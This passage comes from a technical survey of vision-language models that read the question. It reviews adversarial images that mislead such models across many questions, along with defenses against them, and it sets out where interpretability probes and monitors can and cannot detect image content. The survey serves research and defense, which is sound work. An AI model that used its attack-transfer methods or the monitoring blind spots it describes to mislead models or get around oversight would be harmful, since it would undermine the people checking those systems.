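The gain on textbook questions is large enough to matter, but access to the question doesn't explain it. The 7B model scored 38.5% whether its image tokens could attend to later text or only to later image tokens.

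A variant of the method that needs less compute also casts doubt on the role of the text. It keeps the causal mask, pools the scores that an image token would have given to later tokens, and adds the result to the score of the first token in the sequence. The image token never receives the values of the later text, and only the weight on the first token changes, yet the 7B model still scored 37.5%. Since the first token is usually an attention sink, the altered masks may help mainly by changing how much attention it receives.

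Liu, Choi and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they opened a similar mask in LLaVA 1.5. We can't infer much from either result about what a model could do if it were trained with the open mask from the start, as PaliGemma was. Testing that would require training the same model twice, once with each mask.

### Connectors that receive the question

The idea of giving the question to the connector dates from 2023. BLIP-2, released that year, kept its vision encoder and language model frozen and trained only a small transformer between them, the Q-Former. The Q-Former starts from 32 learned vectors that are the same for every image. These vectors attend to one another and, through cross-attention, to the encoder's features. The 32 output vectors become the image tokens, however many features the encoder produced. Before fine-tuning on a specific task, the Q-Former works from the image alone,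 but the version fine-tuned for visual question answering also receives the question.

InstructBLIP adds the instruction to the Q-Former's input for every task. The 32 vectors can then attend to the instruction before they attend to the image, so their queries to the image features depend on the instruction.

In the toy example from the discussion of the causal mask, a connector averaged two image tokens with values 1 and 3 into one token with value 2. The language model could not distinguish that image from one with values 0 and 4, whatever the question. Suppose the connector still produces one token but weights the two values according to the question. If the weights under question A are 0.88 and 0.12, the first image gives 1.24 and the second gives 0.48. The language model can now tell the images apart without receiving more tokens.

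Thirukovalluru and colleagues recount how connectors with a small fixed number of tokens later lost ground to models that split an image into tiles and pass on hundreds of tokens per tile. Böhle and colleagues' compression test showed how much a Q-Former loses on documents when it isn't given the question. A question-aware connector can better select what to keep.

Balaji, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Recurrent Tokenization*, revive the idea with a variable number of tokens. Their module, QART, takes 729 patch features from a frozen encoder and scores each patch for its relevance to the question. It discards patches below a threshold. A few tokens, initialized from the question, then collect information from the remaining patches, and a decoder tries to reconstruct those patches' features from the tokens alone. If $A$ is the set of relevant patches, $v_i$ a patch's feature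 vector of length $D$ and $\hat{v}_i$ its reconstruction, the coverage is

$$c = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{\lVert \hat{v}_i - v_i \rVert^2}{D} < \delta\right],$$

the share of relevant patches with an error below $\delta$. If 30 of 40 relevant patches pass, coverage is 0.75. While coverage is too low, QART adds tokens and repeats the process, up to a maximum of 32.

A LLaVA model using QART scored 76.4% on VQAv2 with an average of 29 visual tokens. Without QART, it scored 81.4% with all 729 tokens and 74.7% with a 32-token Q-Former. QART's advantage was much larger on Visual7W, where the model must pick the box in the image that answers a question. QART scored 82.0% on this task, compared with 59.9% for the best of eight token-deletion methods.

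Balaji and colleagues also isolated the effect of using the question to choose patches. In their test, the system had to retrieve images that contain a named object, which may be small. The top result was correct 92.0% of the time with QART, but 79.7% when the tokens could draw on every patch. The tokens still received the query in the second version, so the 12-point difference measures only the benefit of narrowing down the patches.

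### Adding the question to the vision encoder

A question-aware connector still selects from a grid that the encoder computed without the question. TIE, the encoder that Thirukovalluru and colleagues built at Meta, lets the question influence the grid itself:

1. A separate language model, T5-Large, converts the question into a sequence of vectors.
2. The vision encoder appends these vectors to the image patches.
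3. In every layer, each patch attends to the other patches and to the question vectors. The question vectors do not attend to anything, but they pass through the layer's feed-forward network, which adapts them to that layer.
4. After the last layer, the encoder drops the question vectors and sends the patches to the connector as usual.

The number of image tokens doesn't change. If the image has several tiles, the encoder processes each one separately with the same question.

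TIE training started from finished PLM models and updated only the vision encoder and connector, using 37 million images with questions. The baselines were ordinary PLM models that continued training on the same batches for the same number of steps. With one tile per image, TIE raised the average over eight benchmarks from 60.5 to 62.0 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 64.3 to 65.5 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

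Documents benefited most, and the benefit was largest when the model had few tokens. The table shows DocVQA scores for the smaller model.

| Image tokens | Baseline | TIE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.7 | 61.0 | 10.3 |
| 256 | 68.6 | 73.9 | 5.3 |
| Up to 512 | 66.7 | 71.8 | 5.1 |
| Up to 1,024 | 83.7 | 86.7 | 3.0 |
| Up to 2,048 | 84.1 | 86.9 | 2.8 |

One would expect this pattern if the question helps the encoder decide what to keep. A page contains far more than 64 vectors can hold, so knowing which line matters helps a lot. It helps less with 2,048 vectors because they can hold most of the text.

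TIE with four tiles also beat the baseline with eight, by 68.8 to 67.9 on average. That win is modest, because doubling the tiles had raised the baseline by only 0.6 points, and the baseline with eight tiles still scored higher on half of the benchmarks, including ChartQA and TextVQA. TIE's largest lead was on InfographicVQA, where the extra training had made the baseline worse. The original PLM model scored 54.7 there with eight tiles, the baseline 52.1 and TIE 58.3.

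To find out what the question contributes, the researchers varied the text they gave the encoder but always gave the language model the real question. All figures are averages for the smaller model with one tile.

| Text for the encoder in training | Text for the encoder at test time | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 60.5 |
| Instruction and question | Instruction and question | 62.0 |
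| Instruction and question | Instruction and "Summarize the details in the image" | 61.5 |
| Instruction and question | Instruction only | 60.5 |
| Instruction only | Instruction only | 60.5 |
| Instruction and a repeated letter | Instruction and a repeated letter | 60.3 |

The version trained on a repeated letter uses as much computation as TIE but gains nothing, so training with real questions matters. At test time, replacing the question with a generic request for a detailed summary keeps about two thirds of the gain, so most of TIE's average advantage doesn't come from fitting the image tokens to the current question. Training on questions about names, totals and dates may have led the encoder to preserve such details, and the generic request may be enough to make it do so. The specific question matters more on DocVQA, where the generic request keeps only half of the 5.3-point gain.

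### Modulating and looping a frozen encoder

TIE retrains the vision encoder. Han, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaLoop*, leave the encoder's weights frozen and use the question to adjust the signals that pass through it. A small network condenses the question into one vector. For each chosen block of the encoder, another small network turns that vector into three sets of numbers: scales $\gamma$, shifts $\beta$ and gains $\alpha$. If $h$ is the state at a patch and $f$ is the block's attention or feed-forward operation, the update becomes

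$$h \leftarrow h + (1+\alpha)\odot f\big((1+\gamma)\odot \text{LN}(h)+\beta\big),$$

where LN normalizes the state and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. For example, if one entry of the state responds to red lines and the question sets its scale to 0.5, the operation receives that entry at 1.5 times its usual strength. With all three sets at zero, as at the start of training, the encoder works exactly as before.

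The same numbers apply at every patch, so the question can't single out a location directly. It can strengthen the features that matter, and the effect varies across the image because the image content varies.

AdaLoop also runs part of the encoder more than once. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the first two blocks process the image as usual, and the next 12 then form a loop:

$$z_t = R(z_{t-1}; q),$$

where $z_t$ is the state of all patches after round $t$ and $R$ stands for the 12 modulated blocks. After each round, the remaining 18 blocks and the connector produce image tokens, and the language model answers. The system stops when two answers in a row agree, or after three rounds. In a maze, one round might establish which cells connect to the start and the next might extend the path from there.

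Han and colleagues tested this on six kinds of computer-generated puzzle, including mazes, metro maps, tangled paths and overlapping symbols. They trained every version on the same 600,000 puzzles, plus 100,000 general examples. They fine-tuned the connector and language model even in the version without conditioning. The table shows percent accuracy on new puzzles of the same difficulty.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | With conditioning | With conditioning and looping |
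|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.9 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 62.6 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.4 | 57.7 | 61.8 |

The increase from 49.9% to 60.0% could come from the question, from the 16 million trainable parameters that conditioning adds, or from both. A control with Qwen2.5-VL-3B separates these effects by giving the modulation networks the same empty question every time.

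| Modulation | One pass | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| Same for every question | 57.8 | 60.9 |
| Depends on the question | 60.0 | 64.6 |

In a single pass, the added parameters account for 7.9 of the 10.1 points and the question for 2.2. In the looped version, the question adds 3.7 points. Looping without any modulation adds only one point, probably because the frozen blocks were not trained to process their own output.

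Results on these puzzles may underestimate how much the question helps. A maze looks very different from a metro map, so the encoder can often recognize the type of task from the image alone. The task is harder to infer from a photograph, since a question about a single street scene could concern a license plate or the weather.

The PaliGemma 2 result bears on whether conditioning the encoder still helps when the language model's image tokens can already attend to the question. The first PaliGemma's attention mask allows this. Han and colleagues write that they kept each model's own "causal/prefix attention conventions", which implies that their PaliGemma 2 baseline allowed it too, though they don't say so outright. If so, conditioning the encoder still added 9.8 points, close to the gain in Qwen2.5-VL. They ran the empty-question control only on Qwen2.5-VL, so it is unknown how much of the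 9.8 points came from the question.

*iGVLM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar modulation but keeps an unmodified copy of the encoder beside the modulated one and adds their outputs. In the LLaVA 1.5 setup, this raised accuracy on MMStar from 30.3% to 34.7% for the 7B model and from 32.8% to 36.4% for the 13B model. Gains on VQAv2, GQA and POPE were below one point. Without the modulation, the 13B model still scored 35.1% on MMStar, so about two thirds of its gain did not depend on the question. Removing the unmodified copy instead cut the score to 27.3%, well below the baseline, so the unmodified copy was more important to this system than the question-conditioned one.

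SteerViT, another 2026 encoder, injects text into intermediate layers to direct the image features toward a named concept.

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) describes LIVE, a system with no language model at test time, so its encoder must process the question itself. LIVE combines the image and question into one vector and picks the candidate answer whose text vector is closest. On GQA, an encoder of this kind scored 71.2%, while the same type of encoder without conditioning scored 12.0%. The gap is unsurprising, because no later stage reads the question if the encoder doesn't receive it.

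LIVE's best-known result is 76.3% on MMVP, a test of visually similar image pairs. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 42.0%, but the two scores may not be comparable. The earlier encoders' category scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be if each category had 15 pairs and a pair counted only when both items were answered correctly. LIVE's scores include 76.7% and 83.3%, which are not multiples of one fifteenth, so Mao and colleagues may have counted single items instead. That would raise the score expected by guessing from 25% to 50%.

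### What conditioning costs

An encoder that depends on the question has to run again for each new question, and the language model can't reuse its stored keys and values for the image. In the earlier example of ten questions about one image, the language model would process more than eight times as many positions, and the encoder would run ten times instead of once. With a question-aware connector, as with an open mask, only the encoder's grid can be reused.

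For a single question, the overhead is modest. TIE took 0.16 seconds per example instead of 0.15 and used 4.1 GB of memory instead of 3.5. iGVLM's 7B model processed 11.1 examples per second, down from 13.5. AdaLoop needs an estimated 1.3 times the computation of a single conditioned pass if it always runs three rounds, and 2.2 times if it generates an answer after each round to decide when to stop. QART ran at 0.87 times the original speed with one example at a time and 1.53 times with eight, because the shorter sequences then saved more time than building them took.

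For several questions about one image, TIE can encode the image once with the generic request "Summarize the details in the image" and reuse the stored result. This keeps most of the gain from conditioning the encoder on each question.

A more serious drawback is that the representation may lack information the question did not mention. If someone asks for a total in a table, a footnote that qualifies the total may matter just as much. The missing information may also matter for follow-up questions. With QART, a question about panel A could lead the module to discard every patch of panel B, so a later question about panel B would require new image tokens. TIE keeps tokens for the entire image, but Thirukovalluru and colleagues trained it only on the first question of each conversation, so their results don't show how well its tokens work for follow-up questions.

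Balaji and colleagues tested part of this risk. They gave QART only a broad category, such as "mug", and used its tokens to find pictures of one particular mug among similar ones. QART beat DINOv2, which uses no text, by 6.7 points on their main measure, so it preserved details within the object that the prompt did not mention. It beat SteerViT by 8.4 points, which puts SteerViT slightly below DINOv2 and suggests that steering can lose detail. The test does not cover content outside the named object, where the loss should be greatest.

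Liu, Li and colleagues built MM4, a small benchmark with four questions for each of 180 images. The 13B model with iGVLM answered all four correctly for 23 images, compared with 18 for LLaVA 1.5. But it answered at least three correctly for 71 images, compared with 77 for LLaVA 1.5. Re-encoding the image for each question did not clearly make the model more reliable across questions.

A conditioned encoder could also copy the question's words into the image tokens, as question-first prompts might. Scores on POPE, a benchmark with questions about both present and absent objects, show no sign of this. TIE raised the smaller model's score from 87.4 to 88.1, and iGVLM raised LLaVA 1.5's from 85.4 to 85.9.

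### Whether a general encoder is enough

Much of this evidence is compatible with a simpler design, in which a strong encoder describes the image in detail and the language model extracts what is relevant to the question. The original 1-billion-parameter PLM, which uses up to 36 tiles and no text in its encoder, averaged 71.6 on the eight benchmarks, while TIE's best average, with up to eight tiles, was 68.8. Adding pixels and tokens therefore helped more than adding the question, although a large image then takes 9,216 tokens instead of 2,048. Gu and colleagues' selectors also found useful image tokens without the question when given the type of task.

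Extra training can also replace extra processing of the image. Han and colleagues trained the single-pass version of Qwen2.5-VL for three times as many steps, which brought its training compute close to that of the looped version. It then averaged 49.9% across the ordinary and harder puzzles, slightly above the looped version's 48.5%. But the longer training did more damage to general skills, with the single-pass model falling to 71.6% on MMBench, compared with 75.5% for the looped one.

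Two of the four large commercial models that Han and colleagues tested did better on the puzzles than any of the small specialized ones. On a tenth of the test set, Gemini 4 Argon scored 86.1% and GPT-6 Astra 82.2%, without training on the puzzles or using tools. They averaged about 6,100 and 2,900 tokens per answer, most likely including long reasoning during which they could return to the image tokens many times. This suggests that repeated readout can do the work that AdaLoop moves into the encoder. But long reasoning alone is not enough, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62.8% and Grok 4.6 29.2% while writing more than 20,000 tokens per answer. Han and colleagues do not say how the commercial models encode images, and these models are probably far larger than the specialized ones.

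The argument for a general encoder, which doesn't read the question, is weakest when the model can use only a few image tokens, as TIE's 10-point gain with 64 tokens shows. Video, long documents and small devices all limit how many tokens are available per image. The argument is also weaker for systems that ask one question per image, since they wouldn't reuse cached image features anyway. It is still unclear whether encoders that read the question help very large models, because the language models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters and the vision encoders had all been pretrained without questions.

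## Adversarial images tested across different questions

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a model answers wrongly. Researchers limit the alteration with a budget, such as 8/255, which lets each color value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An untargeted test counts any wrong or changed answer as a success, while a targeted test requires one particular reply, such as "unknown".

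In image-first order, an altered image presents the same altered states to every question, which suggests that one image could mislead the model on many questions. But the effect varies because each question weights those states differently. In the toy example with two image tokens, suppose an alteration changes the second token's value from 3 to 0 and leaves the keys unchanged. Question A puts 12% of its weight on that token, so its attention output falls from 1.24 to 0.88. Question B puts 88% there, so its output falls from 2.76 to 0.12, a drop about seven times as large.

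More generally, let $\Delta h$ be the change in all the image states and $g_q$ the gradient of the correct answer's score for question $q$, which measures how sensitive that score is to each part of the states. For a small alteration, the score changes by about

$$\Delta s_q \approx g_q \cdot \Delta h.$$

An attack on question A searches for a $\Delta h$ that makes this product strongly negative for A. Its effect on question B depends on how similar the gradients for A and B are. If an alteration made the image states identical to those of another picture, the model would answer every question as it would for that picture. The architecture allows both an attack that affects only A and one that carries over to every question, so only experiments can show how far attacks transfer.

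Early results were mixed. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that models remained fairly robust at answering questions when the attack targeted only the vision encoder. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) reports that images altered without using any prompt disrupted answers to several types of question and also affected other models with the same encoder.

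### Transfer across prompts in 2024

*An Image is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu et al., 2024) directly measured transfer across prompts. The attack altered photographs within a budget of 16/255 and succeeded only if the model replied exactly "unknown". The prompts included general questions, questions about the particular photograph, and requests for a label or a caption. The table gives the success rate for images built with one prompt, with ten, and with ten plus a method designed to withstand changes in wording.

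| Model | Where the prompt enters | One prompt | Ten prompts | Ten, designed for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B | Text positions, which read the image by cross-attention | 22 | 62 | 74 |
| BLIP-2 | Language model, after the connector | 34 | 71 | 86 |

The image features in both models are the same whatever the prompt, but adversarial images built with one prompt usually failed with others, so identical features are not enough for transfer. Using more prompts to build the images helped only up to a point. On OpenFlamingo, going from ten prompts to 100 changed the simpler method's result from 62% to 60% and the improved method's from 74% to 77%.

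Other text in the prompt also affected the attack success rate. When Luo and colleagues added two example images to OpenFlamingo's prompt, the rate fell from 62% to 54% for the simpler method and from 74% to 70% for the improved one. The altered image's features stay the same, so the drop must come from readout.

Counting only exact replies as successes understates how many answers an altered image affects. When any change in the output counted, images built with one prompt succeeded 61% of the time. That figure probably overstates the harm, because it includes captions that the model only reworded.

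The method designed for transfer also did best on the third model, InstructBLIP, whose connector takes the prompt as input. However, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 used different language models in these tests, so the results do not isolate the effect of the connector. *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings and extended the tests to LLaVA.

### Rephrased and unrelated questions

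Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, tested newer open models that use token insertion. They built each altered image using one question and a fixed target reply, then tested it with that question, rephrasings of it, and questions unrelated to the picture. The table shows the percentage of replies that exactly matched the target, first for a standard attack and then for one designed to transfer.

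| Model | Standard: same question | Rephrased | Unrelated | Designed for transfer: same question | Rephrased | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 69.2 | 52.0 | 23.8 | 98.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 92.8 | 34.1 | 3.5 | 97.8 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 88.0 | 79.0 | 66.2 |

Rewording the question defeated the standard attack on InternVL2.5 about two thirds of the time. Unrelated questions are a harder test because answering them requires little from the image, but the attack designed for transfer worked on nearly all of them. Transfer within the same architecture can therefore range from almost none to almost complete, depending on how the attacker built the image.

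Wang and colleagues also found that, in the middle layers, the answer tokens attended more to the image than to the text when an attack transferred, and that this pattern broke down when the attack failed. When they removed the part of their method that encourages the pattern, success on unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 14.0% in a test with one target reply. This drop is better evidence than the correlation alone that transfer depends on how strongly the answer tokens attend to the image.

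A large change inside a model can also have little effect on its answers. *Mind the Spike* (2026) tested attacks on massive activations, the extremely large values found in visual attention sinks. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, attacks with a budget of 1/255 changed these activations in nearly every attempt, but accuracy on VQAv2 fell only from 72.6% to 70.1%. In InternVL3.5-4B, it fell from 63.8% to 58.9%. The losses may be small because sink tokens contribute little visual information, as the earlier work on sinks suggests.

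### One altered image, two kinds of question

*Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an error can affect some questions and spare others. The study altered 200 photographs so that BLIP-2 would refuse to reveal private details but still answer ordinary questions. It used 240 private questions, on topics such as names and medical conditions, and 190 general ones. Most of these questions were not used to make the altered images.

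BLIP-2 output "Unknown" for 93.0% of the private questions and its original answer for 92.4% of the general ones. The language model gets the same image vectors for both kinds of question, so the difference must come from how it uses them.

The second figure may be somewhat too high. Bai and colleagues counted an answer as unchanged if an automatic similarity score exceeded 0.9, and short answers with opposite meanings, such as "yes" and "no", can score high. But the measure does detect refusals, since only 43.1% of the general answers counted as unchanged under an earlier method designed to produce "Unknown" for every question.

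The effect was much weaker in other models. In LLaVA 1.5, the same images changed only 10.4% of answers to private questions, even when any change in the answer counted as an effect.

### Does a question-aware connector help?

If the connector reads the question, the altered vectors differ from one question to the next, which might limit how well an attack made for one question works on others. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test, using 32 photographs with 50 questions each. InstructBLIP with the Vicuna-7B language model scored 78.0 on the original images, 57.1 on images built to mislead it on one of the 50 questions, and 42.4 on images built to mislead it on all 50.

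An attack designed without knowing any of the 50 questions gave nearly the same score, 44.9. It used ten random questions unrelated to the photograph and aimed to disrupt the connector's output instead of the final answer. Even a single random question lowered the score to 45.7. Although the connector uses the question, the damage evidently was not confined to the question used in the attack.

The QAVA team ran the same attacks on BLIP-2. The table compares models with the same language model, using random questions in every attack.

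| Model | Original images | Attack on the final answer | Attack on the connector's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | 62.1 | 29.4 | 32.3 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | 74.5 | 49.8 | 34.3 |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XXL | 62.1 | 29.1 | 26.9 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | 73.0 | 48.6 | 34.3 |

The attack on the final answer lowered InstructBLIP's score by about 25 points and BLIP-2's by 33. But the attack on the connector hurt InstructBLIP more than BLIP-2, lowering its score by 10 more points with the smaller language model and 4 more with the larger. These results show no consistent benefit from giving the connector the question. They also can't isolate the effect of doing so, because InstructBLIP's connector had received further training on instructions.

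Much of the damage probably occurs in the vision encoder, before either connector acts. Images built to attack InstructBLIP's connector lowered the score of BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL to 28.2, slightly below the 32.3 from images built on BLIP-2 itself. Attacks that force a specific reply transfer much less well. In the 2024 experiments, at most 8% of attempts to force the answer "unknown" transferred between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. An attacker can apparently damage the features both models use without controlling either model's answer.

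Comparisons between token insertion and cross-attention are less informative. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, a cross-attention model from Meta. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, accuracy on VQAv2 questions fell from 87.4% to 76.8% for LLaVA and from 42.8% to 36.2% for Llama. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on this benchmark, so something in the setup was probably wrong, and we can infer little about cross-attention from Llama's smaller drop.

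No published study appears to compare question-independent and question-aware vision encoders under the same attack. TIE, an encoder that attends to the question in every layer, would be a good test case. Researchers could keep its weights the same and give it the real question in one condition and a fixed request for a summary in the other. The language model would receive the real question in both. For each condition, they would alter images to make the model answer one question wrongly, then measure how much accuracy falls on that question, on rephrasings of it, and on other questions about the same image.

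The transfer rate would be the average loss on the other questions divided by the loss on the attacked one. For example, a loss of 40 points on the attacked question and 10 on the others gives a rate of 0.25. If reading the question limits transfer, the rate should be lower when the encoder receives the real question. The test should also include attacks built with many questions, since attacks built with one can greatly understate how much transfer is possible.

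### Making the vision encoder robust

Most vision encoders never receive the question, so making an encoder more robust could protect the answers to every question. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the encoder learns from altered images. FARE and Sim-CLIP apply it to a pretrained CLIP encoder while keeping the encoder's output close to the original, so that an existing language model can still use that output.

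*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared these encoders in LLaVA 1.5 with one trained on altered images throughout large-scale pretraining. The attacks had a budget of 8/255. Caption scores measure agreement with human captions, and question scores are accuracy in percent.

| Vision encoder | Captions, original | Captions, attacked | Questions, original | Questions, attacked |
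|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| Robust pretraining | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with adversarial training of the connector and language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Robust pretraining helped far more than fine-tuning an already trained encoder, but the attack still halved question-answering accuracy. The robust encoders also lost detail. On the original TextVQA images, accuracy was 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 39.0% with robust pretraining and 31.0% with FARE.

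Adversarial training later in the model did not compensate for an encoder that was not robust. With ordinary CLIP, training the rest of LLaVA on adversarial images lowered the caption score on original images to 54.8, and the score under attack was still zero. The encoder with robust pretraining also outperformed CLIP and FARE in OpenFlamingo, so its benefit does not depend on inserting image tokens into the language model's input.

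Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, also pretrained an encoder from scratch on altered images, and report robustness gains of about 30% on captions and 20% on questions over earlier defenses. Fine-tuning alone tends to produce smaller gains. For example, the method in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) beat FARE by 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 on questions at 8/255.

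A newer model, Qwen3-VL, is also vulnerable. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that, in a test on 300 photographs, an attack with a budget of 16/255 lowered the model's accuracy to 28.7% on captions and 37.9% on questions. A defense in the vision encoder raised these figures to 76.7% and 73.8% without reducing accuracy on the original images.

Robustness to tiny alterations may not extend to natural variation in how things look. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), robust versions of CLIP did worse than the ordinary version in most tests of such variation.

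### Adding noise or changing the question

Malik and colleagues defended ordinary CLIP without changing its weights, by adding random noise to each image before the model processed it. This raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. It also raised the cosine similarity between the attacked image's tokens and those of the original from 0.53 to 0.71. The defense still worked when the attacker expected this kind of noise, but the researchers caution that it does not extend to an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

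Changing the prompt can also reduce the effect of weak attacks. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024), adding a random string to the prompt raised LLaVA-7B's caption score on altered images from 22.8 to 105.4, compared with 119.0 on the originals. LLaVA normally places the image before the text, so the string could not change the image tokens. They must still have contained most of the information needed for the caption, and the attack worked only with the original wording. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger attack, rewording the prompt gave only marginal gains.

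*PDA* (2026) describes a defense that asks the model several rephrasings of a question and simpler sub-questions, then combines the answers. It can correct an error if most of these variants still get the right answer. They often do for adversarial images built with a single question, but much less often for images designed to transfer across questions. In the three models above, those images produced the attacker's reply on 79% to 97% of rephrasings.

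## Where interpretability and oversight tools should look

Someone who wants to check what a vision-language model is doing has to choose which hidden states to inspect. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. From a state $h$ it computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

and it reports, for example, a weapon in the picture if the score exceeds a threshold. A probe cannot find anything that the state does not contain, so the model's design and the order of the prompt limit what each location can reveal.

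### A map by design

The architecture determines where image information is the same for every question and where the question can first affect it, as the table shows.

| Design | Same for every question | Question first affects image information in | Inspect the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token insertion, image first | Encoder, connector, all image positions | Question tokens | Once |
| Token insertion, question first | Encoder, connector | Image positions | Again for each question, inside the language model |
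| Full attention over image and question (PaliGemma) | Encoder, connector | Image positions | Again for each question, inside the language model |
| Cross-attention (Flamingo, MOSS-VL) | Encoder, connector | Text positions, from the first cross-attention layer | Once |
| Question-aware connector (InstructBLIP) | Encoder | Connector output | Again for each question, after the encoder |
| Question-aware encoder (TIE) | Pixels | Encoder layers | Again for each question |

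When the image comes before the question, a tool can screen the image positions once and reuse the result for later questions, but only while the text before the image stays the same. The outputs of an ordinary encoder and connector do not depend on that text. For Qwen3-VL, a full screening should also cover the image positions after the third layer, by which point the model has added its extra image features.

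The next table covers the places to inspect in an image-first model.

| Place | What a probe can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image positions | What the picture shows, signs of tampering | What the user will ask, what the model will use | Detection tested, limits inferred from the mask |
| Closing delimiter | A summary available to later text | Details missing from the summary, the later question | Role tested by patching and knockout in a few models |
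| Question tokens | Image content relevant to the words so far | Anything that depends on later words | Tested with probes and patching |
| Answer position | The answer the model is about to give | Dangers that the model saw but did not act on | Tested with probes and patching |

Prompts with several images may need more than one probe. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that information from independent images and audio clips interleaved with text reaches the answer along parallel routes, so a probe on one route could miss the others.

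### Probes compared by position

In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) trained probes at every layer of three models on yes-or-no questions about documents, charts and simple images. In most cases, probes on the average image token stayed close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and probes on the last token did best.

The image tokens may still contain the necessary information, but a probe on them has to predict the answer to "Is the background black?" without access to the question. Another question about the same picture could have the opposite answer. Kawasaki and colleagues point out that averaging over hundreds of tokens can also hide a small detail.

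A fixed target avoids the first problem. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B diagrams of labeled shapes joined by arrows and trained probes to find properties such as the color of shape A. Among image positions, the probes worked best around shape A. Among question tokens, accuracy for most properties rose sharply at the word that named the target. This is direct evidence that question-specific image content first appears where the question names its target.

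Their first probes sometimes reached near-perfect accuracy by detecting a color in the patch, whether or not it belonged to shape A. Adding diagrams with no shape A to the training data solved this. Near-identical pictures can create another shortcut if one is in the training data and the other is in the test data. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which probes a model for hazards on construction sites, keeps both pictures of each pair in the same set.

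A probe can also find information that no longer affects the answer. Yoshida and colleagues took the image positions where the probes worked, replaced their states with an average state, and compared the loss with that from replacing the same number of random positions. For questions about a shape, the extra loss was 52.0 points at layer 0 of the language model, 10.4 at layer 18 and zero at layer 35, but the probes' accuracy changed little from layer to layer. By layer 35, the model had probably already transferred the necessary information to the text positions.

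During that transfer, neither the image positions nor the text positions hold all the relevant information. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a test that replaced hidden states in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with those from a matching run. At block 24, the benefit was 0.374 for the image positions alone, 0.364 for the text positions alone and 0.879 for the whole prompt. A monitor that reads only one group of positions in those layers could therefore miss much of the relevant information.

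Probes are often more accurate than the model's own answers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 68.0% of Kawasaki and colleagues' questions about colors and shapes correctly, while the best last-token probe scored 92.8%. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 100,000 labeled examples of the task. Fine-tuning the whole language model on the task reduced the gap from 24.8 points to 4.3, but a gap of 16.3 points remained on reading words.

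The vision encoder can likewise contain the correct value when the model's answer is wrong. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) showed this for scatter plots in two token-insertion models and the cross-attention model Llama 3.2 Vision, using probes to read a point's coordinates from the encoder. Each kind of point, such as a red square, needed a separate probe because the encoder has no access to the question. Patching also showed that information about a point spreads to other parts of the grid in deeper encoder layers, so a probe confined to the point's own location may miss some of it.

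A probe's failure at the encoder is weak evidence that the information is missing. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) tested whether probes could recover objects and their typical colors from grayscale pictures. In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, this information was hard to read from the encoder but easier to read after the connector. Probing both places takes little extra work and can prevent the false conclusion that the encoder lacks the information.

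Patching between paired inputs, or replacing the probed states as Yoshida and colleagues did, gives better evidence of what the model uses than two popular shortcuts, heat maps and knockouts. A heat map can highlight attention sinks that contribute almost nothing to the answer, and a knockout can trigger a fallback route that the model does not normally take.

### Screening an image before the question

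Some checks do not need the question at all. A platform could screen each uploaded image for tampering once and apply the result to every later question. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common version,

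$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(h-b))\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b,$$

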